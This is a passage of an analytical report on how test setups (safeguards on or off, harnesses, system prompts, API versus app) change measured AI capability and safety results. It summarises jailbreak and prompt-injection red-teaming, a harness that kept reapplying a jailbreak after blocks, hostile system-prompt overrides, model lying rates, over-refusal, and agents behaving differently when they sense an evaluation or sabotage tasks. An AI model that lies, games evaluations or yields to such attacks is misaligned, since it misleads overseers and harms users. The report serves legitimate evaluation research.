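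Apollo could compare these rates only with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. GPT-5.5 showed such signs in 27.7% of samples at "xhigh". METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so two evaluators can work with the same developer on the same model and have different evidence. Apollo did compare Astra's false labels with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it can't show whether Astra improved partly because it had greater test awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol.

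SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had the clearest division between setups for testing abilities and setups for testing refusals. It received a pre-release version of Astra, a version that didn't refuse biology requests, and two configurations with safeguards. It tested Astra's biological abilities with OpenAI's production classifiers off. It tested refusals on a configuration with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

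Even with the classifiers off, the pre-release version refused some questions, so its score depends on how the tester counts refusals. SecureBio leaves refusals out, and Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI ran a set of SecureBio's virology questions and got 55.8%. That figure rises to 63.1% when OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to estimate an upper limit on what the model knows. To compare virology scores across companies, a reader needs to know how each one counted refusals.

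Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking in closed environments without public internet access, whereas agents in AISI's July runs could download tools. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cyber safeguards were off for Irregular's test, but they probably were, since a version that blocked such work could hardly have solved so many.

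Two other tests were run with safeguards on. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacks on AI systems, measured prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-team companies searched for jailbreaks through a testing API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is stronger evidence than a failed search by ordinary customers, who don't get that feedback.

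Some testers ran the model in more than one harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test of how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments. Besides the main runs, ARC Prize tried Astra in a second harness that let it write and run its own code in a sandbox. Reporting the two sets of results separately lets readers see which abilities come with extra tools.

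GPT-6 Astra is not OpenAI's newest model. METR's list of published evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes no Gemini, Claude Fable or GPT-6 model, so it does not cover all frontier models. The latest entry, from 22 September 2026, is Claude Opus 5.5, evaluated in partnership with Anthropic.

### Developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used APIs, and each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models to avoid interfering with the other's tests. OpenAI left Claude's extended reasoning on in most cases and labelled the results obtained without it.

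These choices suited a comparison of the models themselves, but they make some results a poor guide to how the products behave. In OpenAI's tests of hallucination (confident false statements), for instance, the models had to answer factual questions without browsing the web, and the Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions. Refusing to guess is reasonable when a model cannot look anything up, but someone using Claude with web search might have received a correct answer.

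Each company also knew its own models much better than its rival's, and may have unintentionally built its tests around the prompts and settings that suit them. This could have made the other company's models perform worse, or misbehave more, than they would in a familiar harness. Both companies cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

### The unrestricted Grok 4.6

xAI gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without its standard safeguards so that they could test its hacking ability. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers this in one sentence, which states that the evaluators received "an unrestricted configuration" and corroborated xAI's own results. xAI does not identify the evaluators in that passage or give their scores, tools, system prompt or effort level. A reader cannot judge how hard they tried to elicit dangerous abilities, or what they would have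 counted as disagreement.

xAI's own cyber tests are clearer. Without safeguards, in the company's Grok Build harness and at high effort, Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberGym. With the standard safeguards on, it complied with 6.9% of requests in a different test that should have led to refusals. The first figure measures ability and the second measures willingness to help, so a news report that quoted only one would mislead readers about what customers can get.

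The same card describes outside tests on ordinary work in much more detail. For example, xAI reports that Vals AI ran a benchmark of legal tasks in which Grok 4.6 had six file and command-line tools, three sets of instructions for handling office documents, and no internet access. The model scored 15.8% at high effort. Other companies ran coding and engineering tests, and xAI generally names the harness and effort level for each.

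Most of the rival models ran at maximum effort, while Grok ran at high effort. One rival is listed as "Fable 5 (max, with fallback)". xAI does not explain the phrase, but it may refer to Anthropic's option of retrying declined requests on another Claude model. If so, some of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5 came from a different model. The score would then reflect what a customer with the same setup would get, but it would be the combined score of two models.

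When xAI published the card in August 2026, the public could use Grok 4.6 through the API, coding tools and office software, but not on the Grok website or in the phone apps, where xAI planned to add it later. Outsiders could not yet test the model as ordinary Grok users would use it, and results from that month may not apply to the website and app version.

### Testing without the developer's help

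Independent groups have fewer choices when they test a closed model such as GPT-5, because they have to use the public API or the app. If a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, testers can run a copy and choose the whole configuration. METR marks only three of the 15 model reports on its list as having no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which publish their models' weights.

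The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o through the API. It sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and published the results in October 2025. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5's answers also encouraged users to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. CCDH concluded that the newer model was less safe, although OpenAI had promoted it as an advance in safety.

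OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API to test the model behind ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT itself, which has further protections. It added that the results did not reflect changes made in early October, including an updated GPT-5 that was better at recognising distress, automatic routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, and parental controls.

OpenAI is right that the 53% does not measure how often ChatGPT would have given a child a harmful answer. But OpenAI did not publish a rate for the same prompts in ChatGPT, so its reply establishes only that results from the API and the app could differ, not that the app was safe. CCDH's result also matters to people who don't use ChatGPT, because other companies build chatbots on OpenAI's API and may add few protections.

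OpenAI's own practice gives some support to CCDH's approach. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to be safe enough without them. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tests Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Running CCDH's prompts with and without ChatGPT's protections would have shown how much those protections helped.

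The headline makes the comparison between the two models look more certain than it is. If the answers were independent, two equally safe models would show a gap of 11 harmful answers out of 120 by chance about one time in six. The difference in how often they invited further conversation is far too large to be due to chance. Whether such invitations are harmful depends on what the model offers to do next.

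CCDH had used the app itself a few months earlier. For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They got harmful answers, sometimes after saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. Because the conversations took place in the app, with ChatGPT's protections in place, they showed that a child could get such answers from it at the time.

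A few conversations can't show how common such answers are, though. To measure that, CCDH sent each of its 60 prompts through the API 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The conversations and the API test together made a stronger case than either alone. The API makes it easier to repeat a prompt under fixed settings, but even this project's headline rate didn't measure how often the ChatGPT app gave harmful answers.

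The table lists the main configurations. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the published account of the test. For GPT-6 Astra, that account is OpenAI's.

| Test | Version and access | Prompt, tools and effort | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and railfree versions through the API, with raw reasoning | ReAct harness; system prompt, effort and sampling not stated | Removed in the railfree version; which version produced the estimates not stated |
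| AISI, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others, July 2026 | Special access as a trusted partner | Simulated networks, with open internet access | Developers' cyber classifiers off |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | The product's own browser and computer | On |
| AISI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Custom versions and internal documents | Access to the safety monitor's reasoning | Some switched off to test the others |
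| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | API, with raw reasoning in at least some tests | Other models simulated all tools in the cyberattack test; system prompt not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Near-final version for three days, with reasoning visible for two | Six simulated environments; "xhigh" and "max" effort; system prompt not stated | Not stated |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Pre-release version, version without biology refusals, two safeguarded configurations | Questions and agent tasks; system prompt and effort not stated | Classifiers off for ability, safeguards on for refusals |
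| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Version not stated | Closed environments without internet; effort not stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Version with safeguards enabled | Coding, tool use and computer use; effort not stated | On |
| Four red-team companies, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Special testing API | Feedback on which stage blocked a request | On |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's models, 2025 | Public models through APIs | Claude's reasoning on in most of OpenAI's tests | Some external safeguards relaxed |
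| Outside cyber evaluators, Grok 4.6, 2026 | "Unrestricted configuration" | Not stated | Standard safeguards removed |
| CCDH, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, October 2025 | Public API | None of ChatGPT's own prompt or features | None of the protections that ChatGPT adds |
| CCDH, ChatGPT, August 2025 | Consumer accounts for invented 13-year-olds | The app's own | On |

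## Which configuration does each kind of claim need?

The right setup for a test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. In the dispute over GPT-5, CCDH tested a model that any business can build on, while OpenAI defended an app with more protections. Testers can avoid such mismatches by writing down their claim first and then choosing a setup that fits it. Most claims concern what a model can do, how it behaves in everyday use, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model.

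### From the claim to the setup

Let s(c) be the score that a model gets under configuration c, for example the share of tasks it completes. A capability claim is about the best result that somebody could get from the model:

capability(u, B) = max s(c), over all c in C(u, B)

Here u is the user, B is a budget of money, time or attempts, and C(u, B) is the set of configurations the user could build within that budget. A state hacking unit can build very different configurations around the same model than a hobbyist with a chat subscription can, so a capability claim should specify the user and the budget.

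Nobody can try every configuration, so the best score a tester finds may be below the true maximum. Chance can also make the best score too high. Suppose three setups each have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs 100 tasks in each. Random error typically moves each score by about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the three scores will average about 54%. Choosing the setup on one group of tasks and measuring its success rate on another removes this bias.

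A claim about everyday behaviour needs an average:

everyday = sum over c of w(c) × s(c)

The weight w(c) is the share of real use under configuration c. The test questions must also resemble what people really ask. Williams and colleagues came close to this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations, since a representative sample of traffic contains each kind of use in roughly the right proportion. Outsiders seldom know the weights. A low average can also hide a lot of harm, because a failure rate of 0.01% over 100 million conversations is 10,000 failures.

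For a safeguard claim, the tester keeps the deployed safeguards g in place and looks for the attack that gets past them most often:

breach(g, B) = max h(g, a), over all attacks a that cost at most B

Here h(g, a) is the share of harmful requests that succeed when the attacker uses attack a. The tester may change anything a real attacker could, such as the wording, the number of attempts or the software that sends the requests, but must not change the filters.

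A comparison needs the same configuration for both models:

difference = s_1(c) − s_2(c)

Identical settings don't guarantee equal conditions, as Anthropic's effort levels show, and one harness may suit one of the models better.

### An invented example with four scores

In this invented example, a company sells Model K through a chat app, a coding tool and an API. Testers give it 1,000 programs with known security flaws and ask for a working attack on each. Such requests come both from security staff testing their own software and from criminals attacking other people's.

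With the normal safeguards on and no attempt to get around them, Model K succeeds on 5% of the programs in the chat app, 30% in the coding tool and 20% at the API defaults. The chat app receives 60% of such requests, the coding tool 30% and the API 10%. Its average success rate in everyday use is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 14%.

The testers then try to get past the safeguards in the coding tool. Pretending to own the software raises the success rate from 30% to 34%, and splitting the attack into harmless-looking steps raises it to 45%. The company then lends them a version without safeguards, which scores 40% on plain API calls, 58% with tools, and 72% with tools, maximum effort and ten attempts per program.

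| Question | Configuration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What could a skilled group do with the model if nothing held it back? | Safeguards off, tools, maximum effort, ten attempts | 72% |
| How often does an ordinary request produce a working attack? | All three products, weighted by use | 14% |
| How much can an attacker get past the safeguards? | Coding tool with its safeguards on, best attack found | 45% |
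| Does Model K beat a rival in the same simple setup? | API defaults for both | 20%, against 26% for the rival |

It would be misleading for the company to cite the 14% as proof that Model K is bad at hacking, or for a critic to present the 72% as what customers get. Which model ranks higher can also depend on the configuration. If the rival reaches only 65% in its own best setup, it is ahead of Model K at the API defaults but behind under strong elicitation.

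The relevant estimate also depends on who the user is. Somebody who stole Model K's weights could remove the filters, so the relevant estimate would be 72%. A customer can't remove them, so the best known setup for a customer is the attack that reaches 45%. For customers, a capability claim and a safeguard claim can therefore require the same test.

In *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (2026), Saxton describes what seems to be a real case of this mix-up. When Claude Fable 5 came back into service in July 2026, a new classifier sent security-related requests to another model. Fable 5's score on a debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and people online concluded that the model had got worse. But only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5, and the benchmark scored every rerouted task as zero. Saxton's figures don't quite fit together, since three perfect scores and nine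 zeros would average 25.0, but rerouting could clearly explain most of the drop.

Scoring a rerouted task as zero supports neither a claim about Fable 5's capability nor one about what customers get in everyday use. To measure the model's capability, the testers needed to switch the classifier off or leave those tasks out. To measure what customers got, they needed to grade the other model's answers.

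### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is the most complete attempt by a developer to match claims to test setups. In it, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each.

For claims about capability under strong elicitation, the tester should use the strongest credible setup for a capable user. The report should explain why that setup fairly represents the claimed ability and state the tokens, cost and time used. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester should report that score as a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. An attack that works 2% of the time and costs $50 per attempt costs an average of $2,500 per success, which a criminal group might be willing to pay.

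For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every model. Testers can use one shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance to give each model a reasonable chance to do well. They can also give each model its own optimized harness, but the report should label that test as a comparison of systems.

To test a claim about safeguards, the tester should mount the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, including any software such an adversary would write. For instance, when AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a harness that kept applying their jailbreak after the model blocked a request.

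OpenAI wants every report to state the claim, the nature of the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distortions such as cheating or refusals. Its description of the tested system covers the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, but doesn't list the system prompt or sampling settings separately. OpenAI's definition of a harness includes prompts, but a tester could satisfy the list by naming the harness without publishing the prompt. OpenAI also makes disclosure of these details subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

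OpenAI requires at least one run in Codex and calls this a "common floor", so testers can still build a stronger setup. The floor is sensible for a capability claim, because a score from a weaker setup than customers already use would understate what customers can do with the model.

OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This suggestion is harder to accept because, according to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Codex and Claude Code are each optimized for their own company's models. If so, testing both companies' models in Codex holds the harness constant but gives OpenAI's models an advantage.

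OpenAI has an interest in how these tests are run, since it sells the models and decides who gets special access to them. Some of its advice, such as using strong elicitation, goes against that interest because it tends to uncover more dangerous abilities, although it also makes the models look more impressive. Its warning that too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness in safeguards is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that has to defend those safeguards. Evaluators can protect themselves by deciding on the adversary and the budget before they see any results.

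### Tests of misaligned tendencies

The playbook has no category for everyday behaviour. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment (a model's tendency to act against what people want from it) and says more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. A harness that keeps a model working for longer may also change the kinds of misbehaviour testers need to look for.

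This is a large omission, because many safety tests measure tendencies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. Measuring a tendency can require either an average or a maximum. Suppose an agent sabotages its task once in 10,000 ordinary sessions but in 30% of sessions under one unusual instruction. Someone estimating next month's incidents needs the average, while someone deciding whether to give the agent control of important systems also needs the 30% figure and has to judge how likely that instruction is to occur.

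*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a study at OpenAI of how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models studied succeeded less often in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, though testers might expect models to behave better in tests.

The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the evaluation's purpose. When the researchers told an agent only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. So a model's idea of the purpose is likely part of the cause, although the gap also depends on how well the researchers matched the test situations to the real ones. An outside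 tester who finds bad behaviour in an artificial setup therefore can't assume that the product behaves at least as badly.

### A deliberately fixed setup

OpenAI presents METR's time-horizon suite as an example of an appropriately fixed setup. METR gives every model the same tasks, scores them the same way and fits the same kind of curve to the results, so that people can follow progress across models.

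The harness is less fixed than the rest of the configuration. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a harness, such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, and make changes to prevent spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Using separate tasks to choose the harness keeps lucky scores from inflating the final result. METR holds this procedure constant but lets the harness vary a little, so that a poorly suited harness doesn't make a model look weak.

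Even a fixed setup has to change when models become too capable for it. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. The rest were left out, partly because some were no longer publicly available. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons therefore rose from about 16 to about 59, although neither model had changed.

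METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the new software. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the two ratios are closer than they look. They still show that a comparison holds only for the tasks and setup behind it. Dividing the new GPT-5 figure by the old GPT-4 one would give a ratio of 25, which neither suite supports.

Some critics object to the harness itself. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent practical progress came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test models both in those products and in its own harness. METR had already tried this with several models, and in February 2026 it reported a further check on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It recalculated the results many times from random resamples of the data to see how much of the difference between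 harnesses could be luck. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat METR's Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions and picks the highest-rated one, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One reason may be that Codex and Claude Code are designed for a person to check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report for a user who didn't exist and offered to do more. Using a product's harness without a user therefore doesn't fully recreate the production configuration. The check covered only two models, and METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, so other models might gain more from their own harnesses.

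Harnesses that give a model similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the same model's success rates in different harnesses stayed within 8 percentage points of each other, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A comparison with a tight token budget could therefore favour one model simply because the shared harness wastes fewer tokens with it than with the others.

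METR's January test suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A long time horizon on such a suite is weak evidence about everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from general benchmark scores and compared them with figures from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The harness can't explain the whole difference, because the estimates are extrapolations while the companies' figures are measurements,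 and real work is messier than test tasks.

### API defaults or the production configuration?

Many testers can test only one setup, and they often have to choose between plain API calls and the product. The API has several advantages. Anybody with an account can repeat the test without guessing at a hidden prompt. Models from different companies can receive the same input without their apps' different search tools and memory. The API setup is also usually more stable, because a company can change an app's prompt, routing or filters at any time without telling anyone. Many businesses also start from something close to plain API calls.

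Defenders of production testing can reply that API defaults may also include the provider's hidden text and effort levels. Businesses also add instructions and tools, so few of their customers use the model without them.

Those additions change what can go wrong. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's example, hallucination might lead a general model to state a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments to process the wrong refund. A standard benchmark can't reveal the last error because it doesn't connect the model to a payment system. The institute therefore wants evaluators to test whole systems with realistic tasks and users, and warns that a high rank on a public leaderboard doesn't make a model fit for a particular use.

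OpenAI reached a similar view after incidents with a model that works on long tasks. It paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the observed failures, reasoning that tests should match the kind and length of work in real deployment. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Outsiders can sometimes copy part of a product too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes adapting the system prompt of Claude's app to make an informal test of the model's behaviour more realistic.

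One model can have many production configurations. It may run in a chat app, a coding tool and thousands of other companies' products, and no outsider can test them all. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concedes that system results depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments. A good result in one product may also come from a filter that another product lacks. If a chat app refuses a dangerous request, the tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked it.

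When a system does badly, the institute's approach is to test its components separately and read its logs. If private data leaks, for example, evaluators can check whether it escaped through a tool or in the final answer, and learn which safeguard to repair. Without the company's help, evaluators usually can't test the components separately or read the logs.

An outsider can still run the same requests through both the app and the API. A claim about a named product should be based on the product's score. A claim about the model that businesses build on should be based on the API score, and the tester should publish any system prompt used to get it. If both use the same version of the model, the difference between the scores estimates the combined effect of the company's additions. In the invented example, the chat app's additions cut successful attacks from 20% to 5%. A business that built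 on Model K's API without its own protections would get none of that reduction.

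## How much does the system prompt change measured behaviour?

To find out how much of the difference between an app's score and an API score comes from the system prompt, a tester has to change only the prompt and keep the model, questions and grading the same. Developers and academics have published several such comparisons. Some found no effect, and others found changes of more than 50 percentage points.

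### The Grok model cards

xAI relied heavily on the system prompt to make Grok 4 safe. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company put its refusal policy in the prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks and an instruction to be honest. It calls such instructions its primary safeguard against tendencies like deception and manipulation. The card, from August 2025, lists results for the API and the web app separately:

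| Test | What the figure measures | API | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusals, with a jailbreak in the user's message | Share of harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AgentHarm | Share of malicious agent tasks answered | 0.14 | Not reported |
| MASK | Share of questions on which the model lies | 0.43 | Not reported |
| Political bias | Average score from 0 (none) to 1 (significant) | 0.36 | Not reported |
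| Virology Capabilities Test | Share of questions answered correctly | 0.60 | 0.71 |

xAI measures lying with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. It first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then separately asks what the model believes, and counts a lie if the first answer contradicts the second. For political bias, xAI asks pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model scores how much the two answers differ in tone.

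xAI reports that the prompt "sharply reduces" deception and political bias, but it prints no rates without the prompt. A lying rate of 0.43 could be down from 0.5 or from 0.9. The card also has no honesty or bias results for the web version, even though xAI's stated reason for measuring bias is that Grok 4 runs on X, where it could influence public debate.

The largest difference between the two columns is in virology, and xAI does not explain it. The refusal policy probably did not cause it, because xAI removed its safeguards for this test. Web search could have helped, but the web version was only 1 to 2 points better on two other tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and 3 points worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The gap might also be due to chance. If the test had about 100 questions and the answers were independent, two equally good versions would differ by 11 points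 or more about one time in ten. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 lists another virology score for Grok 4, 0.55. The earlier cards used only the text questions, and the later card does not mention that restriction, so questions with images may explain the lower score.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, has the comparison that the first card lacks. Grok 4 Fast lied on 47% of the MASK questions when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. xAI then added a short instruction to answer truthfully, not mislead the user, and point out the truth if asked to present something false. The rates fell to 21% and 54%. With 1,000 questions, neither drop is likely to be chance.

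The same instruction had almost three times as much effect when the model could reason. A plausible explanation is that reasoning gives the model a chance to apply the instruction before it answers. xAI had noticed that Grok 4's reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly.

The instruction also closely matches what MASK tests, so it may reduce lying less in ordinary conversations. One passage of the card says xAI had adopted the instruction for Grok 4 Fast, but a later one says the deployed prompt does not contain it. The later passage is probably correct, since it is more specific and introduces the new figures. If so, 47% is the rate for the model as xAI deployed it, and 21% is the rate a customer could get by adding a few sentences.

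In November 2025, xAI moved its honesty measures from the prompt into training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports only tests run with the production system prompt. Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of the MASK questions with reasoning and 46% without, both slightly more than Grok 4. Its sycophancy score, which measures how much a user's wrong suggestion changes the model's answers, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without. The model, the training and the prompt had all changed, so these figures cannot show whether training works better or worse than an instruction. xAI also admits that its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts by mistake, so Grok 4's rate of 0.00 does not cover the other five languages in the test.

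A model that follows its system prompt more closely will also follow a harmful one more closely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an audit in which another model builds scenarios that pressure Grok to misbehave. The table shows how often each version cooperated with misuse when it worked as an agent, before and after the auditors replaced its system prompt with one that encouraged misuse:

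| Model | Agent test | With the system prompt overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

xAI blames the increase on Grok 4.20's better instruction following. It suggests that the same trait may explain why Grok 4.20 lies less, on 27% of questions in a modified version of MASK. If xAI is right, a test with a well-meaning prompt and a test with a hostile one would move in opposite directions as models become more obedient. The card does not give the number of scenarios, so some of the differences in the table may be noise.

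### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it leaves out its system prompt when testing how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. In long conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%.

The Claude app has a different setup, with a system prompt that includes guidance on sensitive conversations and a classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The app may therefore do better than 86%, but the post gives no score with the prompt. The published figures are closer to what a business gets from the API, since Anthropic's *System Prompts* states that updates to the apps' prompts do not apply there.

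Anthropic has also used the system prompt to make Claude more politically neutral. Fortune (2025) reports that the company told Claude in its system prompt to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, and trained it not to sway users on important political questions. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Because Anthropic used both the prompt and training, the 94% doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

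Like xAI, Anthropic checks whether a harmful system prompt can make a model misbehave. In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is slightly more susceptible to such prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most measures of alignment.

OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, so they too measure the model more than the product. Its replays of ChatGPT conversations came closer to measuring the product, but they did not separate the system prompt's effect from that of the tools and other software.

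### Does a prompt improve judgement or just increase refusals?

If a model refuses more harmful requests after a tester adds a system prompt, it may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognize things.

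Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a new prompt raises these shares to 93% and 31%, d′ is still 2, but c falls to −0.5. Someone who looked only at the refusal rate for unsafe requests would think the model had become better at recognizing harm.

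Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and gave them to 13 models, keeping the requests fixed for each model. The average c was 0.302 for prompts that prioritized refusal and 0.553 for prompts that prioritized answering, and the difference went in the same direction for all 13 models. The priorities had less effect on d′, and most of the differences between them were not significant. For example, the average d′ was 2.46 for prompts that prioritized answering and 2.25 for those that prioritized evidence. Across models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 4.08.

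For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the study's average, these numbers mean that switching from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more readily, but did not reliably improve d′.

The prompts also changed how often models asked a clarifying question, which they did in 47.4% of responses when the prompt prioritized clarification and in 32.3% under the other prompts. A test that records only refusals and compliance would miss most of this change.

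The evidence is much weaker for the leading models. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were unsafe, so a single answer could move a model's H by more than 12 points. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the responses, and its final labels matched a human rater's for 69% of 105 responses from the three leading models. The main statistical tests compared the prompts with each other rather than with no prompt. Each prompt was short and had a single priority, unlike the long prompts of real products.

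### Large effects in security and agent tests

A much larger effect appears in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), which tested two Gemini models with every combination of a neutral or security-oriented system prompt and a neutral or security-oriented user prompt. It measured recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches:

| Model | Both prompts neutral | Only the user prompt security-oriented | Only the system prompt security-oriented | Both security-oriented |
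|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

Averaged over the two user prompts, the security-oriented system prompt raised recall by 32.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user prompt also mattered a good deal for Gemini 3 Flash, but its effect depended on the system prompt. The security-oriented user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under a security-oriented one. These opposite effects average to only 0.9 points, so the average understates the user prompt's influence.

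Recall has the same weakness as a refusal rate measured only on unsafe requests. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The security prompt may have made the models better at spotting threats, or just more likely to flag any input as a threat, and it is impossible to tell which from recall alone.

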